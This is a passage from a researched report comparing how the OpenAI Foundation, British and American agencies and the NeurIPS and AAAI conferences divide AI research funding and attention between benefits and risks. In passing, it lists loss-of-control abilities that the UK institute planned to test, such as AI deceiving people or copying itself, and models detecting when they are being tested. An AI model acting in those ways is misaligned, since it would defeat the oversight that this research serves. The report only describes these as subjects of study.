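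The Foundation has a separate programme on jobs. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba propose better statistics on AI's economic effects, support for workers who lose income, and trials of new ways to share the gains, such as public wealth funds. They note that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed and want to measure whether any help leads to better and more stable work. The programme's initial $250 million is at least eight times what Coefficient offered in its call on AI, health and incomes.

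The remaining programmes mostly help organisations use AI. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* describes a project with the Common Health Coalition to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states, where AI tools would help care teams find patients who have dropped out of treatment. The Rockefeller Foundation is a partner in a $50 million programme to improve city services. The People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted money to community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first round was $40.5 million for 208 organisations plus a later $9.5 million. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names the 163 recipients of the second round, including a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville.

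The main announcements up to early December 2026 were:

| Date | Purpose | $ million | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 and spring 2026 | Community groups, first round | 50 | Awards |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | over 100 | Grants not yet final |
| May 2026 | Jobs and economic security | 250 | Commitment, recipients to follow |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | over 130 | Grants not yet final |
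| August 2026 | AI for care teams, starting with hepatitis C | 100 | Commitment to one coalition |
| September 2026 | Public data for health | over 125 | Grants to a first group of recipients |
| October 2026 | Community groups, second round | 50 | Awards to 163 groups |
| October 2026 | City services, with Rockefeller | 50 jointly | Open call |

The company also makes its own grants, which do not belong in this table. In August 2026 it funded 14 policy projects, described in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. One of the grants went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a system to share warnings about biological threats, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

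### How much goes to risks

The split between benefits and risks depends heavily on how one classifies the grants. A simple starting point is to count AI resilience as risk, and health and community grants as benefit. This leaves out the joint programme for cities and the jobs money, which had no recipients in May. The result is $425 million for benefits and $130 million for risks. Each later row in the table below changes one thing from that starting point.

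| Classification | Benefits ($ million) | Risks ($ million) | Share for risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 425 | 130 | 23% |
| Biosecurity counts as a health benefit | 457.5 | 97.5 | 18% |
| Community grants count as neither | 325 | 130 | 29% |
| Community grants count as risk | 325 | 230 | 41% |
| Jobs programme counts as risk | 425 | 380 | 47% |

The biosecurity row is based on a guess that each of the four resilience areas gets a quarter of the money. Zaremba justifies the biosecurity work by saying that AI could help someone design a pathogen, so its stated purpose is to address risk. But Taylor also mentions natural outbreaks, and equipment that cleans indoor air would reduce ordinary infections too. The non-profit SecureBio, for example, has a grant for an early-warning system meant to detect pathogens without knowing in advance which one to look for. That system could do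 a great deal of good even if nobody misuses AI to make a weapon.

Community grants are harder to place because the recipients decide how to spend them and can use any AI product or none. JustFix, a New York group, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction, which sounds like work on benefits. A local newspaper could use its grant to investigate a harmful government algorithm, which would be work on risks. Counting all $100 million on either side would be wrong, but nobody could have divided it accurately when the foundation made the awards.

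The split between benefits and risks depends most on how the jobs programme is counted. Zaremba treats AI's economic effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, which supports counting them as risks. But a wealth fund that shares AI's profits also spreads benefits. If the whole jobs programme counted as benefit, the share for risks would fall to 16%.

Some approved grants are also missing from these totals. The announcements since April total about $755 million, including the $250 million for jobs but excluding the cities programme. Depending on how much of the jobs and cities money the foundation has approved, roughly $200–500 million of its $1 billion in approvals must have gone to other grants. If those grants came to $500 million and all went to resilience, the starting estimate would rise from 23% to 60%. The announcements therefore support the claim that both agendas receive large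 sums, but they don't establish a precise ratio.

Much of the money isn't for research. Excluding the community and hepatitis C grants, the starting point includes $225 million for health research and at most $130 million for research on risks, so risks get at most 37% of the research money.

### The board makes the hardest comparison

With separate programmes, a proposal for cancer data competes with other health proposals rather than with a proposal to test AI for deception. This helps because specialists can judge work they understand and, as with Coefficient's divided budget, speculative projects don't have to beat predictable ones.

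But someone still has to decide how large each programme should be. Suppose the weakest funded health project would do 3 units of good per dollar, while the best rejected safety project would do 5. Moving a dollar from health to safety would gain 2 units, but only the board can move it, because the health reviewers never see the safety project and the safety reviewers don't control the health budget. The board could ask each programme's head to describe the weakest project funded and the best one refused, though it would still need a way to compare a cure with a lower chance of catastrophe.

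Taylor's note lists the programmes and gives a total for the coming year, but no formula for dividing it. The $25 billion commitment also covers health and resilience together. Without a fixed split, the board can respond quickly if the risks change, but outsiders have difficulty challenging its decisions about the split. Applicants can dispute a reviewer's opinion of their proposal, but the application process doesn't cover how the whole budget is divided.

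The choice of board members therefore affects research priorities more than any single call for proposals. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who has worked for years on keeping AI under control, joined the board in September 2026. He may improve its understanding of safety research, but he is only one member.

### Studying the risks of its own fortune

The foundation gets richer when OpenAI does, and it pays for research that could show OpenAI's products to be dangerous. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in the company's value would have cost the foundation about $14 billion in equity, more than 100 times its announced resilience grants. Almeida also points to the shared governance of the foundation and the company. These ties could influence funding even if nobody suppresses a finding, because staff might prefer safety projects that help OpenAI improve its models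 to projects that could justify strict limits on selling them.

The benefits side has a similar conflict of interest. Helping clinics, cities and charities adopt AI also creates customers for AI companies, and open health data make AI models more useful to drug developers. The People-First AI Fund reduces this conflict by letting groups choose any product or none. This rule is good but offers less protection where only a few companies sell suitable models, as with the "frontier AI solutions" that the Rockefeller partnership wants cities to use.

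The foundation responds that its money supports independent work. Zaremba has said he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, and outside scientists reviewed the Alzheimer's strategy. SecureBio is an important case because it also assesses the biological risks of AI models, sometimes before their release. It told the foundation that the grant would not influence what it said about any company's models, and it says the foundation is "fully aligned with that principle".

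The promise is sensible, and SecureBio has a strong reason to keep it, since an evaluator that flatters its funder soon loses its value. The promise covers what SecureBio says, but it doesn't guarantee another grant if SecureBio says something unwelcome. Long grants paid in advance and money from several funders would protect evaluators better. The foundation could also fund research whose findings might reduce OpenAI's sales, and let somebody else choose the researchers.

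The link to OpenAI has one possible advantage. Most funders can only pay for a safety test and hope that companies act on the result. The foundation governs OpenAI, so it could insist that the company delay a model that failed. Using that power would answer the objection better than more grants would.

### Two smaller funders that organise the choice differently

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also separates benefits from safety. Its AI2050 fellowships ask researchers to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050, and to work towards that future. The 2024 group of 25 fellows could receive up to $12 million, an average of at most $480,000 each. A different programme funds safety science. Yet one AI2050 fellow, Roger Grosse, is plainly doing safety research, as he studies how to estimate the probability of dangerous behaviour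 too rare to appear in testing. Measuring Schmidt Sciences' spending on risks by programme name would therefore leave out his fellowship.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, covers both agendas in one call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. It offers grants, typically of $30,000–100,000, along with computing power and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The subjects include community-owned computers, insurance against AI risks and automated nanotechnology. The institute judges all applications partly on how far the project would reduce existential risks from AI.

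A nanotechnology team therefore has to consider how its work might make AI safer, while an Alzheimer's team at the OpenAI Foundation does not have to. This requirement makes different subjects easier to compare, but it favours safety over work whose only benefit is scientific. Foresight also decides part of the funding split in advance by planning smaller grants for human empowerment and for AI insurance and governance than for its other subjects.

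## The United Kingdom and the United States: governments that changed their remits

Governments also divide research money between benefits and risks, but an election can change how they do it. In early 2025 the British and American governments, both fairly new in office, moved public AI research away from the study of bias. Britain did so mainly by narrowing what one institute would study. The United States also cancelled grants it had already awarded.

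### The British institute's first remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's job was to test advanced AI models before and after release, so that companies would not be the only judges of their own products. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

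A policy paper from the same month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for the first tests:

- capabilities that could help hackers, criminals or people seeking weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in the safeguards that developers build into their models
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or making copies of itself

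The remit therefore covered both immediate harms and future risks. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, told a committee of the UK Parliament that he saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety". He considered them old risks that more capable AI would make worse.

The policy paper also gave reasons for a narrower remit. According to the paper, only governments could run some national-security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge, and the institute should do research that universities and companies were not doing. Many university researchers already studied bias. For its work on social effects, the institute planned to build on the work of outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Responsible AI UK, a university-led programme.

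### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

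The government kept the harms that police and security services deal with, including fraud and AI-made images of child abuse, and dropped those that concern equal treatment. Fraud and these images are present harms, so the government was not simply replacing present harms with future ones. It also kept loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle warned in a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that some risks might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them.

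Kyle argued that the country could enjoy AI's economic benefits only if it reduced the risks. He said the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that his department handled those issues elsewhere. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which put discrimination among the first things to test, though it may fairly describe how the staff spent their time.

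Critics had different objections. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the change on bias. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the American research group AI Now Institute, criticises the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as part of a move to use commercial AI models in defence, where their vulnerability to cyberattack could threaten national security.

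The government also announced an agreement that day for Anthropic to help explore how AI could improve public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*). A different government unit made the agreement, but it still gave ministers a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models AISI tests.

A narrow focus is reasonable for an institute with little more than 100 technical staff. But AISI has priority access to leading models, which most university researchers lack, so it is unusually well placed to test a new model for discrimination before millions of people use it. If another funder takes over the subject, its researchers don't automatically get the same access.

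### How a remit removes a topic

AISI opened its Challenge Fund less than three weeks after the renaming. According to AISI's *Grants*, research must fit the institute's remit, and applicants first complete an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest. Only shortlisted applicants write a full proposal.

Suppose 100 teams want to apply to such a fund, 20 of them with projects on bias, and the fund can pay for ten projects. Under a broad remit, reviewers compare all 100 and might choose two of the bias projects. If the remit is narrowed to exclude bias, those 20 teams don't apply or fail the eligibility check, so reviewers never assess the quality of their projects and choose ten from the remaining 80. The success rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, which makes the fund look slightly more generous.

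This saves researchers from writing proposals that have no chance, and an elected government is entitled to choose its priorities. But it leaves little evidence of what the public has lost, because researchers who never apply receive no reviewer's comments to dispute. Some researchers will also describe old work in new terms, as Open Philanthropy suspected after the 2015 grants. A bias audit could become a study of "system reliability" with few changes to the experiments.

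### What AISI has funded since

AISI selected 20 projects in its first completed competition, the Systemic Safety Grants, to study risks that arise when hospitals, banks or energy networks come to depend on AI. The grants were partly meant to improve understanding of how AI systems interact with their social and economic surroundings, which left some room for social research. The Challenge Fund offered £50,000–200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. Applicants had to show that the research would not happen without the money, a requirement much like Laude's test for self-driving cars.

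The much larger Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. It funds research on making AI follow human intentions and remain under human control. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said progress on alignment was too slow compared with progress in AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that later contributions raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

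More than 800 teams applied from 42 countries. AISI's staff first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, originality and other criteria, then helped 101 teams develop full proposals. Outside experts reviewed those, and 60 won grants, about one in 13 applicants.

The winners came from several disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember. Unlike a person, an AI system can have its memory erased between tasks, which may create new ways to influence its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If that works on large models, developers could better predict which solution the training will produce. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system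 in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

AISI promised a second round for summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though AISI promised other academic grants. Irving now leads Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the total for the first round.

The government has since put far more money into security. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, ministers promised an additional £120 million for AISI, £130 million for cyber defence, and £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the whole package at around £600 million.

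OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government is putting into the biosecurity programme. Credits are useful to scientists, but they also encourage a public laboratory to build its methods around those companies' products.

The same package includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. The government therefore still funds work on at least one present harm outside crime, though on a much smaller scale.

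### What remained for research on ethics

Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places" and gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as his example. The competition opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, enough for two of AISI's largest Challenge Fund grants.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British funding agency, pays for most public research on AI ethics. Responsible AI UK began as a four-year, £31 million programme, and UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes its early projects on health and social care, policing and finance. The programme's 2025 annual report (RAi UK, 2025) lists work on accountability for police use of AI and on methods that let affected people help audit AI systems. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, runs the Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) programme, which has £15.9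 million to spend between 2022 and 2028, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*.

Research on fairness therefore continued, as Kyle said, but recent grants have been small. In January 2026 Responsible AI UK announced 11 projects that would share just under £200,000, or about £18,000 each. Even the smallest Challenge Fund grant was more than twice that size. One of the 11 projects will examine AI's effect on the gender pay gap, and another will evaluate software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients (RAI UK, 2026).

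The sums below cover different periods and shouldn't be added together, but they give a sense of scale:

| British programme | Main subject | Announced money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, October 2026 | Testing and research on AI risks | £120 million extra |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | Detecting and countering pathogens | £165 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | Keeping AI under human control | £27 million, partly private |
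| Responsible AI UK | Fair, safe and accountable use of AI | £35 million |
| BRAID | Responsible AI in the arts and humanities | £15.9 million |
| Research on AI and jobs | Changes to work and industry | £10 million a year |

Responsible AI UK and BRAID together have £50.9 million over several years, less than half of AISI's latest increase. Ethics research could still grow, because UKRI's AI research budget will rise from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*.

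UKRI's first AI strategy, from February 2026, lists responsible and trustworthy AI as one of six priorities. It promises to support work on reducing bias, and to require projects to use AI responsibly "where appropriate". But when UKRI announced £1.6 billion for AI over four years, it gave figures only for scientific discovery and computing, together totalling up to £423 million. A later call offers up to £10 million for research on AI systems whose decisions people can understand, according to the UK government's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. Explanations can help people contest unfair decisions and help developers find dangerous behaviour, so this money could serve both framings.

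### Three summits with different names

The names of the international AI summits moved away from safety, but the British funding announced at them mostly did not. At the Bletchley safety summit in 2023, countries promised state-led safety research, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023), and Britain's first contribution was its new institute. A follow-up meeting in Seoul in 2024 brought £8.5 million for the Systemic Safety Grants. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and governments, charities and companies launched Current AI there, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held an AI Impact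 Summit in New Delhi a year later, and one of its clearest research commitments was to safety. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that British ministers announced the larger Alignment Project on the summit's last day.

### Two American programmes of equal size

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of academic computer science, used to have separate programmes for fairness and safety. In 2019 NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for a programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. NSF chose the projects without Amazon's involvement, which was sensible because Amazon sells the kind of software that the researchers might criticise.

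Safe Learning-Enabled Systems followed in 2023, also worth $20 million, half of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. Making a driving system better at recognising pedestrians in standard tests would not qualify on its own, but showing that the system would stop safely on a road unlike any in its training data might well qualify. This rule is more useful than the Future of Life Institute's 2015 exclusion of projects aimed only at capability, because it also applies to work that improves safety and capability together.

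The two programmes were small by NSF's standards, but through them NSF signalled to researchers that both subjects belonged in mainstream computer science. Neither subject had to compete with the other for funding.

### Cancelled grants and new terms

On 18 April 2025 NSF announced it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. By the end of May it had cancelled more than 1,500. Science education lost the most, so this was not mainly a cut to AI research. But studies of online misinformation often use AI, and a project on algorithmic fairness now risked losing its grant if its proposal stressed disadvantaged groups.

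NSF's leaders argued that programmes to bring more people into science should not favour some groups over others, and that research on fighting misinformation could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. Many scientists objected that expert reviewers had already approved the projects, and that stopping a study halfway wastes the money spent on it. In June a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers.

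As the court case illustrates, a cancelled grant is easier to trace and challenge than a changed remit. A cancelled grant has a title, a budget and a team that can sue. People can count such grants and read what the projects would have done. When an agency stops inviting work on a subject, the researchers who would have applied are much harder to identify.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) influences research through partnerships as well as grants. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, in a new agreement with outside partners of its AI Safety Institute, no longer asked for work on AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and told partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

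"Bias" had acquired a different meaning. A fairness researcher might give a hiring program two applications that differ only in the name, one typically Black and one typically White, and compare the scores. A researcher looking for ideological bias might ask a chatbot to praise politicians from each party and check whether it refuses more often for one party. Both are legitimate tests of unequal treatment. The government was concerned that AI models might push political views on their users, but that is no reason to stop testing for racial discrimination.

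*One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) mentions that members of Congress had alleged that NIST's grants for AI safety research fell short of sound science.

Even so, some of that research gained support under another name. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for work on how AI models reach their results, how people can control them and how well they resist attack. The military research agency DARPA would lead a programme on these subjects, with help from NSF and the renamed NIST center. The plan's stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Under the plan, NIST would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

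Both governments kept supporting research on controlling AI but lost most of their interest in fairness. The White House emphasized catastrophe less than British ministers did, but a researcher studying how to detect deception in AI models could hope for funding from either government.

Budgets put these plans in doubt. Bateyko and Levy note that the president's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut federal spending while continuing to fund AI. It would have reduced NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress rejected most of the cut and gave NSF about $8.75 billion. NSF's $400 million investment linked to automated laboratories is 20 times the size of either the fairness or the safety programme, and its main purpose is to speed up science.

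### What 40,514 funding notices reveal

American agencies also influence AI through grants made for other purposes. In 2023 the housing department gave local officials money to fight crime, and some bought security cameras. Reporters then found that officials had used the cameras, some with facial recognition, to watch tenants and collect evidence for evictions. The department said nobody had broken the grant's rules. It later banned the use of new grants for automated surveillance.

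Bateyko and Levy wanted to know how often agencies set such rules in advance. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity, the federal version of a request for proposals, which agencies had published between 2009 and 2024. A search for terms such as "machine learning" found 633. After discarding those that mentioned AI only in passing, the researchers read the remaining 407 closely:

| How the notice promotes AI | Notices |
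|---|---|
| Research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggests AI as a tool for another goal | 109 |
| Education and training | 108 |
| An AI tool as a main result | 60 |
| Partnerships with business | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 notices (about 2%) set specific conditions on AI. Some called for disclosure. For example, one Justice Department notice required grantees to hand over their prototypes so that outsiders could audit them. Others restricted AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to make teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for treating polluted water.

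Few of the conditions addressed a specific danger to the people the AI would affect. Yet 25 notices concerned sensitive uses in areas such as policing, education and healthcare, including predicting whether people on parole would reoffend. If an agency bought AI for a similar purpose, federal rules could require it to test the system and assess its effect on civil rights. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration applied those rules to grants, so this gap predates the changes of 2025.

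Only 68 of the 407 notices (17%) had an AI term in their official summary. The researchers also checked spending records from the 2024 financial year for 55 grant programmes whose notices mentioned AI, and found AI terms in the records of only 36. The records for the housing grants, for instance, mention neither the cameras nor the facial recognition. Anyone who measured federal support for AI from spending records alone would probably miss part of it.

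The notices have the opposite weakness, since they show what an agency hoped to fund and not what it funded. An agency may suggest AI to applicants who never use it. The collection also omits defence agencies, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, so it provides little information about most basic research. And a search for AI terms can't find a subject that an agency has decided to leave out.

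Comparing a funder's notices over several years can reveal changes to its remit. The State Department's human rights bureau at first told applicants that AI projects were "not typically considered competitive". It later wrote that programmes "must not" focus on AI without a clear strategic use for human rights. The list of winning projects alone would not show whether good AI proposals had lost or whether the new wording had kept applicants from submitting them.

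Conditions on grants also have drawbacks. Every extra form takes time, and small organisations may decide not to apply. Where AI plays a minor part in a project, conditions may not be worth the trouble. Bateyko and Levy don't argue that every grant needs them. But agencies can rarely add conditions once the money has gone out, so they have to think about misuse before they publish the notice.

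## NeurIPS and AAAI: required statements, separate tracks and awards

Conferences can set conditions on the papers they publish, much as funders can on grants. Two of the largest AI conferences have done this in different ways. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required all authors to write about the benefits and harms of their work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) instead runs two special tracks at its annual conference, one for socially useful applications and one for AI alignment, and judges those papers by different criteria.

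### A statement from every author

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to describe the ethical aspects and possible social consequences of their work, good and bad. Hecht and colleagues had proposed something similar two years earlier. The organisers argued that machine learning now affected so much of life that researchers should think about harmful uses and failures as well as useful products. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the question didn't apply.

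Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the official guidance was short and partly contradictory. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for a separate team of ethics experts, so an author who frankly described a serious danger risked drawing the experts' attention to it.

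### What influential papers valued before the rule

Harm had rarely come up in the field's most influential papers. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning, all from 2008, 2009, 2018 or 2019. Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) explains that they went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted which qualities the papers presented as valuable. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

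The papers mainly emphasised technical success. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that 87% of the papers in an early version of the study emphasised performance. Efficiency, novelty and generalisation (whether a method works beyond the cases it was built on) were also common values. Most projects were only loosely connected to any social need, and authors hardly ever discussed harm.

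Authors stress what they expect reviewers to reward, so these results are better evidence of the conferences' standards than of researchers' motives. The most cited papers may also be unrepresentative, because a paper that raises the best score on a standard test gives other researchers a score to beat and so a reason to cite it.

### What authors wrote in 2020

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They found that 185 authors or teams (10%) had effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The share would be 7% if every ambiguous statement were counted as a real attempt, and 11% if every one were counted as an opt-out.

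The subject of the paper made a large difference:

| Subject | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Even in theoretical work, three-quarters of authors wrote something, although the organisers had told them they might not need to. Most statements were short, with a median of 138 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. That paper won one of the year's best-paper awards, and some of its authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, fairness and energy use. Few teams could spare people for such work. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under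 half had spent less than one hour.

Neither study measured how many words authors gave to benefits and to harms. The closest evidence is a count of synonyms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words similar to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative". It also contained 1.3 words similar to "strength" and 0.6 similar to "limitation". One in five statements had no word similar to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. An author who wrote that a method could help hospitals, or that it could help the police follow protesters, might use none of the counted words. The true imbalance could therefore be larger or smaller.

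Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors listed only benefits, and a few declared that their work had no negative effects. Others described benefits at length and then added a brief caveat. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, ended its statement by noting that any such method might have military uses. The researchers did not count how many statements fit each pattern, so their examples don't show how often authors played down harm.

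Some authors named concrete consequences. One team, which had designed an algorithm to plan the work of community health workers, warned that it might encourage clinics to replace them with automated calls and texts. Another explained that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health. Less careful authors named only a field in which their method might be useful. A team that had developed a technique for cleaning up images warned that its failure could cause "biases", without saying whether they meant statistical errors or discrimination against people.

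The 300 statements covered these subjects, among others:

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency came first, and many authors treated it as good in itself without explaining who would gain. The social harms were mostly those of the immediate-harms framing. None of the researchers' 11 categories concerned people losing control of AI, though some authors worried about malicious use. Authors could choose which harms to discuss, and they seem to have picked those that their field already discussed.

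### What the statements cannot show

Both studies describe what authors wrote in their statements, which may have had no effect on what they researched. Most authors probably wrote their statement when the project was nearly finished, too late to choose a different project. If somebody abandoned a face-recognition project because the likely harms were too serious, there was no statement to count. The studies also cover only accepted papers from a single year. About 9% of submissions lacked the section, but accepted papers had to include it, so some authors may have written theirs only after learning that their paper had been accepted.

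To test whether the rule changed research, someone would have to compare NeurIPS with a similar conference that had no such rule. Suppose privacy research grew from 4% to 6% of papers at NeurIPS and from 4% to 5% at the other conference. The rule might explain one percentage point of the growth. The rule didn't last long enough for this test, because many projects in the 2020 programme began before it and the organisers dropped it a year later.

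Software may make comparisons over longer periods easier. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) tracks stated values over time and suggests testing next whether they are related to funding sources. This method would still detect only the values that researchers choose to express in an abstract.

### The checklist that replaced it

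The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 had heard from authors who wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the separate statement with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed any potential negative effects, but not whether they had discussed benefits. This was sensible, since authors usually promote their own work without being asked.

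However, the discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements, but authors could fill that page with more results instead. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the 2020 process in many ways encouraged minimal effort. The page limit gave authors another reason to be brief.

The 2026 rule is much the same. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. Under NeurIPS's checklist guidelines, organisers will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. This makes nearly everyone answer the questions, though some may do so without much thought.

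Authors must also follow a code of ethics, which lists eight areas of concern, including discrimination, surveillance, deception and the environment. The safety section covers injuries and deaths that a technology could cause through its direct use, side effects or misuse, but does not mention loss of control. One of the code's few outright bans is on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

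Ethics reviewers mostly see papers that the main reviewers have flagged. In its 2026 call for volunteers, NeurIPS asked them to review up to five papers each. They describe risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but the main reviewers and chairs decide which papers to accept. NeurIPS rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

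This uses scarce expertise efficiently, but it depends on technical reviewers noticing problems. They would probably flag a program that claims to identify criminals from their faces, but a method for predicting medical costs might look harmless to them, even though such predictions have led hospitals to pass over sick Black patients.

NeurIPS also announced a stricter rule for datasets in its May newsletter. Anyone submitting a dataset to the Evaluations and Datasets track must include responsible-AI information in the file that describes the data. Organisers can easily check for this information, and it stays with the dataset when other researchers use it.

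### AAAI's two special tracks

Most papers at AAAI's next conference, in Montréal in February 2027, will again go through the main track. AAAI (2026) explains in its call for the AI for Social Impact track that good research on social problems often differs from a traditional AI paper. The hard part may be collecting reliable data, defining the problem with outside experts, or testing a system in the field. Suggested subjects include farming, disaster response, public health and disability. Most of these fit the public-goods framing, although the list also includes fairness and justice.

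The alignment track covers ways to supervise highly capable systems, protect them from attack, understand how they work and detect when they recognise that they are being tested. It also covers AI systems that carry out AI research, and the risk that users become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The call for papers includes problems in systems already in wide use as well as future risks (AAAI, 2026). The track's stated aim is to put these questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

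Reviewers in the three tracks use different criteria, which AAAI sets out in the two special calls and in AAAI's main call:

| | Main track | AI for Social Impact | AI Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Significant and relevant to AI researchers | Important to society, ideally one that AI researchers have neglected | Central to making AI safe, secure and aligned with human values |
| Novelty | New questions, methods, experiments or analyses | Techniques or insights that could help in other applications | A new method or perspective |
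| Evidence | Sound theory or experiments | Well-supported claims, with weaknesses examined | Enough evaluation to prove the work useful for alignment |
| Earlier research | No separate criterion | Knowledge of work inside and outside computer science | Knowledge of alignment research |
| Practical value | No separate criterion | Likely effect on policy or practice, and materials others can reuse | Measurements, datasets or tools that others can build on |

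AAAI gives a social-impact paper top marks for its choice of problem if the problem is significant and AI researchers have not addressed it adequately. This resembles Coefficient Giving's emphasis on importance and neglectedness, but AAAI considers only neglect by AI researchers, so a problem that doctors have studied for decades could still score well.

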